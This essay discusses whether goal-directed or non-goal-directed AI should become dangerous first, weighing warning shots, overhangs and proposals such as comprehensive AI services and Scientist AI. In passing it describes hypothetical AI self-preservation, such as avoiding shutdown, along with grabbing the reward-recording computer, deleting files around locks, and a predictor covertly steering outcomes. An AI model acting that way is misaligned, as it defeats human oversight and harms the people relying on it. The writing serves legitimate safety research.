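# Whether it is safer to build goal-directed AI first, while it is weak and visibly dangerous, than to build non-goal-directed AI first

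## What goal-directed means, and why the order of building might matter

A goal-directed artificial intelligence (AI) system selects actions because it predicts that they will bring about some outcome, and it changes its plan when something blocks it. A non-goal-directed system only predicts, answers or imitates, without selecting actions to bring about an outcome of its own. The usual example is an oracle, which only answers questions. Most worry about AI catastrophe concerns goal-directed systems, which seems a good reason to build them last, or never. But an argument raised briefly in a forum exchange in early 2019 supports building them first. If somebody is going to build a dangerous goal-directed AI sooner or later, it may be better for the first one to be weak and plainly dangerous.

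### A chess program with and without its search

Chess shows the difference well, because one program can play both ways. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts grandmaster-level engines into those that use classical search, those that combine search with a neural network, and those that use a network alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, are of the second kind. Their networks learned by playing against themselves. Given a position, the network produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (an estimate of who is winning). The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, follows the ones the network rates highly, and chooses the move that looks best after this exploration.

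With the search running, the program picks a move because of where it is likely to lead. If the opponent does something unexpected, the program searches again from the new position and finds another way to reach the same goal, so it is goal-directed in the full sense. Without the search, it simply plays the move the policy rates highest in the current position, which is closer to habit. Psychologists draw much the same distinction in people and animals. According to the forum essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, they say that habits are controlled by preceding stimuli and goal-directed behaviour by its consequences.

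Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search contributes by playing engines against one another, 400 games a pair, and computing Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. AlphaZero's policy alone rated 1777, and with 400 simulated continuations of search it rated 2470. Under the usual Elo formula, that 693-point gap means AlphaZero with search should take about 98% of the points against its own policy. Leela rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it. The paper also tested the engines' value networks. A value network only scores positions, so a program using one to choose a move has to try each legal move and compare the results, which is a single step of looking ahead. This method rated 1992 for AlphaZero and 2418 for Leela, in both cases between the policy alone and the full search.

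Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that we can tell from outside whether a system is pursuing a goal by changing its situation and watching what it does. His example is two players of noughts and crosses. One works out every continuation to the end of the game, and the other looks up the right move in a giant table. Under the normal rules they play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the player who searches still plays perfectly, but the one using the table plays terribly.

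Real systems, including chess programs, tend to combine search and habit in proportions that are hard to determine. AlphaZero's search relies on a value network trained under the old rules, so under reversed rules it would presumably recover only where the search happened to reach the end of a game. Switching off the search also doesn't prove that no look-ahead remains. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and concluded from the network's strength that its weights can hold an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation.

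### A language model before and after someone puts it in a loop

A large language model starts out as a network that predicts the next piece of text. Given the written record of a chess game, it continues the record with a plausible move. Ruoss and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, reached a rating of 1755 against bots on the site Lichess this way. It did not use search to compare moves by their results.

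The same model can be put inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets a language model plan, remember and use tools over many steps. The scaffold sends the model an instruction to win the game and a list of tools, runs whatever command the model writes, returns the result as text, and requests the next step. If the model tries an illegal move, the scaffold returns the error message and the model writes a new plan. The network is unchanged, but the model and scaffold together now choose actions to bring about an outcome and replan when blocked. An AI that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps is called an agent. Most current agents are language models that developers have scaffolded, trained to act as agents, or both.

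The training is usually reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as optimising a system to act in ways that maximise its total expected reward. This plausibly pushes a system towards goal-directedness but does not guarantee it. AlphaZero's network was also trained by reinforcement learning, yet without the search it picks moves from learned patterns rather than by looking ahead.

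Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and had it move to a target square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target in all 100 runs. Rotating or mirroring the map made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system that steers by the target. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. So a system can use a key properly as a means and still tend to move towards keys that don't help it reach its target.

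### Degrees of goal-directedness, and why capability is something else

AI Impacts, a research group, defines goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Behaviour can be more or less consistent, and consistency doesn't require skill. For example, a beginner at chess usually loses but is trying to win, just as a champion is.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this into a number by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available capabilities towards a given goal:

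GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the agent's capabilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. As an invented example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choice would give 15 cm, full use of its measuring skill would give 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness on the task is then 0.5. A model that measures badly but makes full use of the skill it has scores 1, even if its tower is short.

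To estimate the denominator, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated what an agent with those skills could achieve. They ran eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded, and most scored below 1, meaning they did not fully use the abilities they had. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

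The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would not detect a goal that a model had picked up in training. Any test of this kind also requires independent knowledge of what the system can do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates why with a mouse that cannot reach the cheese whatever it does. Wandering at random then looks the same as trying to get the cheese, and a loose definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything outside its influence. Conversely, Arghal and colleagues note that repeated failure may reflect weak ability rather than a lack of goals.

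Still, strength and goal-directedness do not always rise together. If they did, there would be no order of building to argue about. A crude chess program that looks two moves ahead is goal-directed and weak. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the opposite case in BT4, a newer Leela network, which plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

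### Why goal-directed systems carry a special danger

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. A badly aligned oracle can do a lot of harm, but mostly through people who act on its answers. A badly aligned goal-directed system acts on its own, and some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final aim, an idea called instrumental convergence. The standard example is staying switched on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, without fearing death or valuing survival for its own sake, because shutdown would stop it from fetching the coffee. Gaining money, computing power or influence would also help with many goals.

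Chess programs do none of this because they consider only moves on a board, and none of those moves affect the off switch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues more generally that narrow systems, even superhuman ones, are unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape human control. To be dangerous in this way, a system needs both a goal and a model of the world broad enough to include the people who might interfere. It probably also needs the ability to carry out long plans. Researchers measure something close to this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes.

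Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that defenders of the instrumental convergence argument shift between claims of very different strength. Nick Bostrom's version begins with the claim that certain aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. But agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with much that he wants, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument about resistance to shutdown needs substantial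 extra assumptions to cover agents with whole sets of goals, in the particular situations where their acts would lead to catastrophe.

These objections reveal a real gap in the argument, but they do not show that goal-directed systems are safe. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined on moral grounds, but a reply in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do as an agent under pressure to succeed. He also grants that training can instil wrong goals to some degree. One of his examples is a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys and, when placed among many keys, collected them and ignored the chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how an agent could similarly come to value survival for its own sake. The argument about the order of building needs only the modest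 premise that, among the many goal-directed systems developers will build, some may have wrong goals and go to great lengths to pursue them.

### The question of order

The worst outcome considered here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An earlier system might affect the danger from a later one through a warning shot or an overhang. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming but recoverable AI event that many people read as evidence of greater danger to come. An overhang is unused capability that makes a later advance sudden once someone adds one missing part. Leela's network is a small-scale example, because adding search raised its rating by 566 points without retraining.

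Assume that people will eventually build both goal-directed and non-goal-directed systems, and that alignment is still unsolved when the first of them becomes dangerous. Which kind should become dangerous first? A system is dangerous if it can cause serious harm, whether by acting or through what people do with its output. Goal-directed systems have existed for decades, since IBM's Deep Blue searched for winning chess moves, so the question is about which kind becomes dangerous first rather than which is built first.

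"Safer" has to refer to the whole sequence. Let p be the chance that the first dangerous system causes an existential catastrophe, and q the chance that later systems do so if the world survives the first. The total risk is p + (1 − p)q, and the order of building can change both p and q. With made-up figures, a p of 1% followed by a q of 10% gives a total risk of 10.9%, while a p of 0.5% followed by a q of 12% gives 12.4%. Other made-up figures reverse the result. Starting with the less dangerous system may therefore not give the lower total risk, and much depends on the knowledge, tools and rules that the first system leaves behind.

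Developers built capable language predictors first, and widely used agents came later. In early 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still described the most advanced systems as dialogue systems that could plan effectively over only a fairly small number of steps, with much research under way to extend them.

Some people argue that goal-directed systems should come first, while they are weak but already dangerous, because the harm would probably be recoverable and might make effective governance easier. Others argue that non-goal-directed systems should come first, because they are less likely to act against people and could help to solve alignment before strong agents arrive. A third group argues that nobody can really choose the order, or that the outcome depends instead on other things, such as how fast capability grows and how well people control it.

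## The argument for building weak goal-directed systems first

The 2019 argument started as an objection to a safety strategy proposed in a forum essay. The strategy was to design AI systems that could do the work of goal-directed ones without being goal-directed, and to persuade researchers to build those instead. A commenter was not sure this would do more good than harm. If somebody develops dangerous AI before anyone solves alignment, the commenter wrote, the world is probably better off if the first visibly dangerous system is goal-directed than if it is an oracle. The goal-directed system would probably be much weaker, meaning less able to steer the world towards a particular outcome, so it would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. It might also make some ways of governing AI more feasible.

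The comment is only a few sentences long, so the reasoning needs some filling in. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI before anyone solves alignment.
2. A goal-directed system becomes visibly dangerous at a lower level of ability than an oracle does.
3. The world can recover from the harm that such a weak system does.
4. Seeing this harm makes effective governance more feasible.

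The commenter used "dangerous" to mean at least as bad as the drones in the 2017 short film Slaughterbots, which hunt down and kill people. Recoverable harm could therefore include a great many deaths, short of human extinction.

### Why a weak goal-directed system might do visible harm sooner

The commenter did not explain why a goal-directed system would become dangerous at a lower level of ability, but the likely reason is that it acts without a person reviewing its decisions first. Suppose an oracle and a goal-directed system are equally bad at judging which files on a company's computers matter. An employee asks the oracle how to free some disk space, and it recommends deleting the largest folder. The employee sees that the folder holds the payroll records and ignores the advice. Given the same task, the goal-directed system deletes the folder, looking for a way around any lock on it,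 and the damage is visible. To cause harm this serious, an oracle would have to give bad answers that its readers fail to catch, which probably takes much more skill. By the time an oracle is that capable, the harm may be much harder to contain.

This reasoning is weaker for deliberate misuse. A person who wants to make a weapon supplies the goal and carries it out, so an oracle can be dangerous as soon as its answers are good enough. Low ability also doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small, because the damage depends partly on what people let the system control. A crude program in charge of weapons could do more harm than a more capable one with a web browser.

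The essay's author replied that a powerful goal-directed system would still arrive eventually, and doubted that anyone would need the warning. If researchers were building alternatives to goal-directed AI and people were using them, most researchers would presumably already believe that goal-directed AI is dangerous. The commenter partly agreed, saying that if the campaign for alternatives led more researchers to take existential risk from AI seriously, that would be a very strong reason to carry it out.

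The author's reply works well when people choose non-goal-directed designs for safety, as in the essay, but less well when those designs come first for other reasons. Developers built capable language predictors before capable agents, and doing so did not require believing that agents were dangerous, so a warning could still change some minds.

### The difference between tolerating weak agents and speeding them up

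Another participant asked whether the commenter wanted an obvious AI disaster to happen as soon as possible. The commenter did not, and argued only that people deciding whether to prevent recoverable accidents should consider that they might also prevent a pivotal event. Such an event could, for example, make useful governance possible and give researchers more time to work on alignment. Other things may outweigh this hidden downside of prevention. The commenter thought preventing accidents could even be hugely beneficial on balance if the work brought alignment into the mainstream of machine learning.

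The modest claim is hard to reject, because nobody can learn from an accident that never happens. But it doesn't establish how valuable the lost lesson would have been, and for many accidents it may have had very little value.

A much stronger claim is that people should speed up the development of goal-directed systems, so that the first dangerous ones arrive while they are still weak. This needs at least one further premise, that bringing weak systems forward does not bring strong ones forward by the same amount. Declining to campaign against weak agents probably has little effect on later development. But a company that doubles its agent team's budget hires engineers, builds tools and finds customers, all of which help it make a stronger agent next. If weak and strong systems all arrive a year earlier, the world has a year less to prepare for them.

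### The planning overhang

A 2024 online post argued for the strong conclusion by considering where future goal-directed systems would get their skills. Earlier writers on AI risk often expected researchers to begin with goal-directed systems of low intelligence and make them steadily more capable. For a time, such a system would have had about as much influence as an unimportant person who plans badly and does not understand the world very well. Instead, developers produced language models that were good at many things, and improving at planning and forecasting, but did not seem to be pursuing goals in the world.

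The author worries that these models could remove the period of weakness. Suppose somebody builds a goal-directed system that plans badly but can query a language model that plans well. If the system's goal is to raise money, it can ask the model for a plan, carry out the first step, report what happened and ask what to do next. It can now plan roughly as well as the model, although nobody has improved the system itself. The author calls the model's unused planning ability a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates until someone writes a program that can make full use of it.

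The author thinks people will build goal-directed agents even if such systems are restricted and language models are promoted as useful tools, because machine learning researchers love making things. If so, each improvement in language models before agents arrive adds to the capabilities the agents can use. The author suggests, as a possible conclusion, speeding up agent research as much as possible and slowing down work on language models that plan.

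This would also change the value of some safety research. Suppose a technique for understanding the inner workings of language models makes them more reliable and raises their planning from slightly below human level to slightly above it. People and future agents can both use the better planner. However, people could already plan at human level, so the improvement up to that level helps them little, while it helps an agent that could not plan that well a lot. On this view, the technique makes the dangerous period worse unless researchers can also use it to understand or control the agents.

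The proposal has two problems. First, it requires someone to advance agents while holding planners back, but in most current agents the language model does the planning. Faster progress on agents would probably attract more money and effort to improving language models, which is the opposite of what the author wants. The second problem is timing. People would have had to build agents before language models became good at planning, and by 2024 some of the overhang already existed. Rushing to build agents at that point would use up the overhang before it grew larger, which might still be better than waiting, but it would not provide the early encounter with a really weak system that the 2019 commenter had in mind.

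### How much time an early start gives back

In 2023 an alignment researcher put rough numbers on a similar idea. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in turning those models into agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a small extra investment could later produce a large and sudden advance. The researcher compared these neglected improvements to dry tinder. Finding the easy ones early would leave fewer for a later rush of investment to find, so faster progress now would be partly offset by slower progress later.

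He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day, through better agents, would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought that a day when AI systems were very powerful was probably worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. By then, more people would be working on the risks, they could study failures in systems closer to the ones that worried them, and governments would be paying more attention.

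Let *r* be the number of days returned later, and *v* the value of a later day measured in present days. The gain from a one-day speed-up is then:

gain = *r* × *v* − 1

With his central estimates, *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the speed-up breaks even. If no time comes back later, the world loses a day. If 0.9 days come back, it gains the equivalent of 0.8 present days. The value of later time matters just as much. If 0.5 days came back but a later day were worth four present days, the world would gain the equivalent of one present day.

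The answer can be positive or negative within the range he considered reasonable, so it gives little support to a policy of speeding agents up, and he did not propose one. He tentatively guessed that better agent design was good overall, partly because he expected such agents to work in steps that people could follow. But he was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents for the sake of safety, and would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it. Other researchers would look for the same improvements anyway, so a safety-minded person who joined them would achieve little.

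The estimate also depends on how neglected agents are. Speeding up every kind of AI progress by one day would make everything arrive exactly one day sooner. So if a one-day speedup in neglected areas brings later AI forward by less than a day, a one-day speedup in areas that already attract heavy investment must bring it forward by more. He thought software progress in general was on the favourable side and better computing hardware was well on the unfavourable side. A figure for agents in 2023 therefore can't simply be applied to a time when companies are investing heavily in them, because there should be fewer easy gains left.

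He did recommend publishing more information about what existing agents could and could not do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits would be five to ten times as large as the harm from any resulting acceleration. Without a major warning shot, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, he expected this kind of information to be an extremely important influence on policy. This matters for the 2019 argument because it offers another way for people to see the danger. A published test in which an agent tries to break out of a simulated computer might teach some of the same lessons as an accident without anybody getting hurt, though it might persuade fewer people.

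### Whether delay makes an inevitable failure worse

The essay's author also objected that the 2019 comment's argument would count against nearly every kind of AI safety research. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), develops an argument of this general kind. Its main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she will break only a few bones if she falls soon but may die if she falls later.

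In the AI version, the climber is a system growing more powerful, and the chalk is a safety measure that postpones its first failure. The simplest form of the argument assumes certainty that a failure will happen, that it will be worse if the system is more powerful, and that the safety measure will make the system more powerful by the time it first fails. On these assumptions, people should withhold the measure. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so even the early failure they would prefer is a disaster.

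They then relax some of this certainty. Suppose there are spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, so that a high fall sometimes does less damage than a low one. The climber may still be better off without chalk if higher falls do more damage on average. This probabilistic version has four premises:

- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur.
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
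- **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with the safety measure than without it.
- **Common Decency:** we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument applies only to safety measures for things that grow more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous. The argument is also not specific to goal-directed systems. It favours building them first only if they would fail at a lower level of power than other systems, which was the 2019 commenter's premise. If that premise is right, discouraging weak goal-directed AI could mean that the first failures come from more powerful systems and do more harm.

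The probabilistic version still assumes that failure is certain, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a failure without the safety measure would do 1 unit of damage, and a later failure with the measure would do 5. If both are certain, the measure adds 4 units of damage. But if the measure reduces the chance of ever failing to 10%, the expected damage is only 0.5 units and the measure is worth having. The measure breaks even at a 20% chance of failure, and that threshold falls as the later failure gets worse. If the later failure were 1,000 times as bad as the early one, the measure would have to prevent failure more than 999 times in 1,000.

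Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt what they call Optimism, the hope that safety can improve fast enough. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, safety requires precision, and hitting the inner tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all, whereas a powerful machine can do enormous damage at random. Third, even if people used AI to improve safety as fast as the danger grows, the balance between the two would probably fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

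In reply to a defender of alignment, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stand by several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed, one of which is that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. These are reasons to expect a failure at some point, but they don't make one certain, and the philosophers do not measure how fast safety and danger are growing.

People could also accept that the climber will fall and put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary measures to limit damage, but note that these may also change when failures happen. If damage grows at an increasing rate over time, making the timing more variable raises the average damage, even when the average timing stays the same. For example, suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come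 in year 2 or year 8, the average is still year 5, but the average damage is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures would help anyway. Handles on the cliff face would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

The replies most relevant to the order of building concern what happens after the first failure. In one of the philosophers' cases, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack hits the town and is fifteen times as deadly, but we should obviously still save it. So it can be right to do something that makes the first disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that we can't be so sure about later AI disasters. They add that the destruction of the village might lead the town to take precautions,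 which would make the choice more delicate. A warning shot plays essentially the same role in the 2019 argument.

Learning from failure can also be a reason to give the climber chalk. She may learn nothing from a four-foot fall, whereas breaking an ankle in a higher fall would force her to change how she climbs. A severe AI failure might similarly teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. But this reply treats the climbs as separate, and the objection is that one fall can change the next climb. They also consider the view that a severe failure would end all climbing forever, while a mild one would not. They find this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. The 2019 argument faces the same problem, because it depends on an accident that is mild enough to recover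 from and serious enough to change what people do.

One reader objected online that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked the main measure safety advocates want, a pause or halt in AI development. A pause is not much like chalk, because it stops the climber from going higher while it lasts. The philosophers do mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy their argument could support. A lasting halt would make it much less necessary to choose which dangerous system to build first.

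### A worked example

The earlier formula for total risk, *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, can be used to compare the two orders, with *p* the risk from the first dangerous system and *q* the risk from later ones. We can include the effect of a warning by splitting *q* into two parts:

*q* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

Here *g* is the chance that people see the danger and act on it effectively, *a* is the later risk if they do, and *b* is the later risk if they don't. The figures in the table are invented.

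| Quantity | Invented value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the risk from the first dangerous system | 2% if it is goal-directed, 10% if it is not | How capable each kind has to be before it is dangerous |
| Chance that people see the danger | 80% | Whether a weak goal-directed system would show that it is dangerous |
| Chance that they act effectively once they see it | 50% | Whether visible danger leads to effective rules |
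| *a*, the later risk if they act | 10% | Whether earlier non-goal-directed systems help to solve alignment or make the first dangerous agents stronger |
| *b*, the later risk if they do not | 30% | The same, and whether the order of building affects the outcome at all |

The value of *g* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so *q* is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. If this later risk of 22% is the same for both orders, the totals are:

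- **Goal-directed first:** 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.22 = 23.6%
- **Non-goal-directed first:** 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 29.8%

Now suppose that building non-goal-directed systems first gives researchers time and tools to make later systems safer, which lowers *a* to 5% and *b* to 20% in this order. Then *q* is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 22.6%. The ranking reverses, even though the first dangerous system is still five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as in the other order. With these figures, building non-goal-directed systems first is safer if it brings the later risk below about 15%.

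A planning overhang would have the opposite effect. If it raised *b* from 30% to 40% in the non-goal-directed-first order while *a* stayed at 10%, that order's total would be 35.2%.

The original gap between 23.6% and 29.8% comes entirely from the assumption that the first dangerous goal-directed system would be weaker. The warning itself adds nothing to the gap, because both orders have the same chance of producing effective action. If neither system led to effective action, the totals would be 31.4% and 37%, and building goal-directed systems first would still look safer. The warning favours that order only if a weak goal-directed system is more likely than a non-goal-directed one to produce a useful response. If only the weak goal-directed system did so, the totals would be 23.6% and 37%.

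The same figures can be used to test the stronger proposal to speed agents up. Suppose that rushing leaves less time to prepare, and so raises the later risk in the goal-directed-first order. The total risk in that order stays below the original 29.8% only if the later risk stays below about 28%, so a rise of just over six percentage points from 22% would cancel the advantage of starting with a weaker system.

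## The argument for building non-goal-directed systems first

Rohin Shah, whose strategy the 2019 commenter doubted, did not think that intelligence forces a system to have goals. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) pointed out that even a very intelligent program can choose actions simply because somebody wrote it that way, without searching through possible actions and rating their results. Other writers had relied on coherence arguments, which show that people can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, for example by leading it through a circle of trades that each cost it a little. Shah answered that these arguments apply only to a system that already has preferences.

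Shah still expected people to build goal-directed AI by default, because it is useful. People have goals and want help with them, and a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find ones nobody had thought of. His example was move 37 by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. But a company that wants a better drug presumably doesn't mind whether the machine that finds it has a goal, so Shah thought alternatives were worth looking for.

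### Designs that might do the same work

One possibility is to limit how far ahead a system plans. Each day a person decides what the system should do, and it plans and acts only until the end of that day. It has little reason to gather money or influence that would only be useful next year. Such a system is still goal-directed, but each goal lasts only a day. Shah did not claim that this was safe, and thought that very powerful planning over a single day probably wasn't.

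A system could also imitate a person by predicting what they would do next and doing it. A commenter objected that people pursue goals, so the system would have to reason towards the person's goal much as the person does to predict what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. Shah replied that an imitator would also be uncertain, so it would take a new kind of resource only if it was confident that the person would, and otherwise might look for more evidence. He admitted that this assumed a better kind of imitation than researchers had at the time. Another participant added that a more capable person is better at achieving their own aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only be better at copying the original person.

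Shah's remaining example is a system that stays uncertain about what its user wants and asks when the options are very different. It has a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it is doing the wrong thing. However, it has to infer what people want from their behavior. Shah accepted that if it did this badly, it would learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

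He argued that nobody knew enough to rule out safe versions of these, and that aligning systems that maximise a reward looked hard enough to make searching for them worthwhile. He did not claim to know how to build them.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that he was roughly equally pessimistic about both approaches. Existing theory about goal-directed agents might one day let researchers reason rigorously about their safety, and such agents are economically efficient without extra work. They might also avoid some human failings, because designers could give them the aim of doing what wiser, idealised people would want. A system that keeps consulting actual people is exposed to whatever corrupts or manipulates them.

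Shah agreed that the biggest drawback of his approach was that non-goal-directed agents are hard to think about clearly, but he expected an informal solution to be good enough. He also argued that a real chance of catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient, so its rivals don't have to match it on everything else. He conceded that a goal-directed AI aimed at idealised humans could solve problems that other designs might not. But somebody would have to specify that aim correctly, which is the problem that made Shah look for alternatives.

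### Many bounded services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a more concrete alternative called comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many services, each of which does a particular kind of task and then stops, instead of one agent that does everything. In Shah's illustration, a planning service spends an hour writing a plan. Another service spends an hour carrying out the next step of the plan and leaves instructions for the step after that. Each service may be goal-directed during its hour, but it is not working towards anything after that hour ends.

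Drexler is concerned with how far a system's goals reach, rather than how much it knows. A blogger sympathetic to his view gives the example of high-speed share trading, where people are too slow to approve each trade. A trading service could do all its learning before deployment, react only to patterns in numbers, and aim at nothing beyond the next number it outputs. This would be safer than the tempting option of telling an AI to maximise profits over many years.

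Together, the services could still form an agent. A planner and a long series of executors might pursue one goal for years, so it matters a lot whether people check the plan between steps. The blogger compares this to a growing pizza company. Its owner can tell a few hundred employees exactly what to do, but with thousands he has to give them broad aims, such as balancing taste against health, and the company starts to act somewhat like an agent. In chess, teams of humans and computers fitted Drexler's picture fairly well for about a decade, until the human became mostly a liability. The blogger guessed that human-level services would arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level agents with broad goals, assuming the leading developers were fairly responsible. That lead could be very valuable if it lasted a decade, but probably not if it lasted only a few months.

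### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has made the most developed case for this order. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. According to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects as a false choice the idea that people must accept agents to get the benefits of AI. He said a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people.

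The plan appeared a few months earlier, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which traces dangerous goals to the two main ways of training AI. One is training by reward. A bear cub will do tricks for fish, but a grown grizzly may realise that it can take the fish from its trainer. A sufficiently capable AI trained this way might similarly find that it would score highest by taking control of the computer that records its score, and then making sure nobody could switch it off.

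The other source is imitation. People have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them, so a system that learns to continue human text may pick up these tendencies. Shah considers imitation one of the safer designs, but the imitator he described follows one person and checks when it is unsure. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, not all of them benevolent.

Scientist AI is supposed to explain what people do rather than copy it. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form:

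probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose that patients recover after taking a new drug. The world model proposes two theories: the drug works (70% probability), or the disease clears up by itself (30%). An untreated patient has a 20% chance of recovery under the first theory and 90% under the second. The system should put an untreated patient's chance of recovery at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%. If it used only the more likely theory, it would answer 20% and be overconfident.

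A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election. To prevent this, the system could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also claims that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

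Bengio and his co-authors proposed three uses for their non-goal-directed system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. It could check what agents propose to do and block actions that are likely to cause harm. It could also help researchers build more intelligent AI, which Bengio and his co-authors consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

### What LawZero had proved by 2026

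In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of the plan into a mathematical argument about the predictor, the component that assigns probabilities to statements.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and things people have said. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts, while most writing goes in as a record that somebody wrote it. For example, the predictor learns that a certain person said red is the best colour, not that red is the best colour. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for what people said. When somebody has made a claim, one of the proposed explanations must be that the claim is true. This should let the predictor estimate whether the claim is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

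Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives the number a chance of going up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number towards +10 without making any errors, by forecasting a 75% chance of going up whenever the number was below +10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above.

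A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this because it has to treat mirror-image situations alike, so any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap but don't analyse how much protection such symmetries would give in realistic cases. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) offers another way to deal with forecasts that affect their own accuracy. A fixed search procedure, rather than the trained network, chooses the answer, and the system reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

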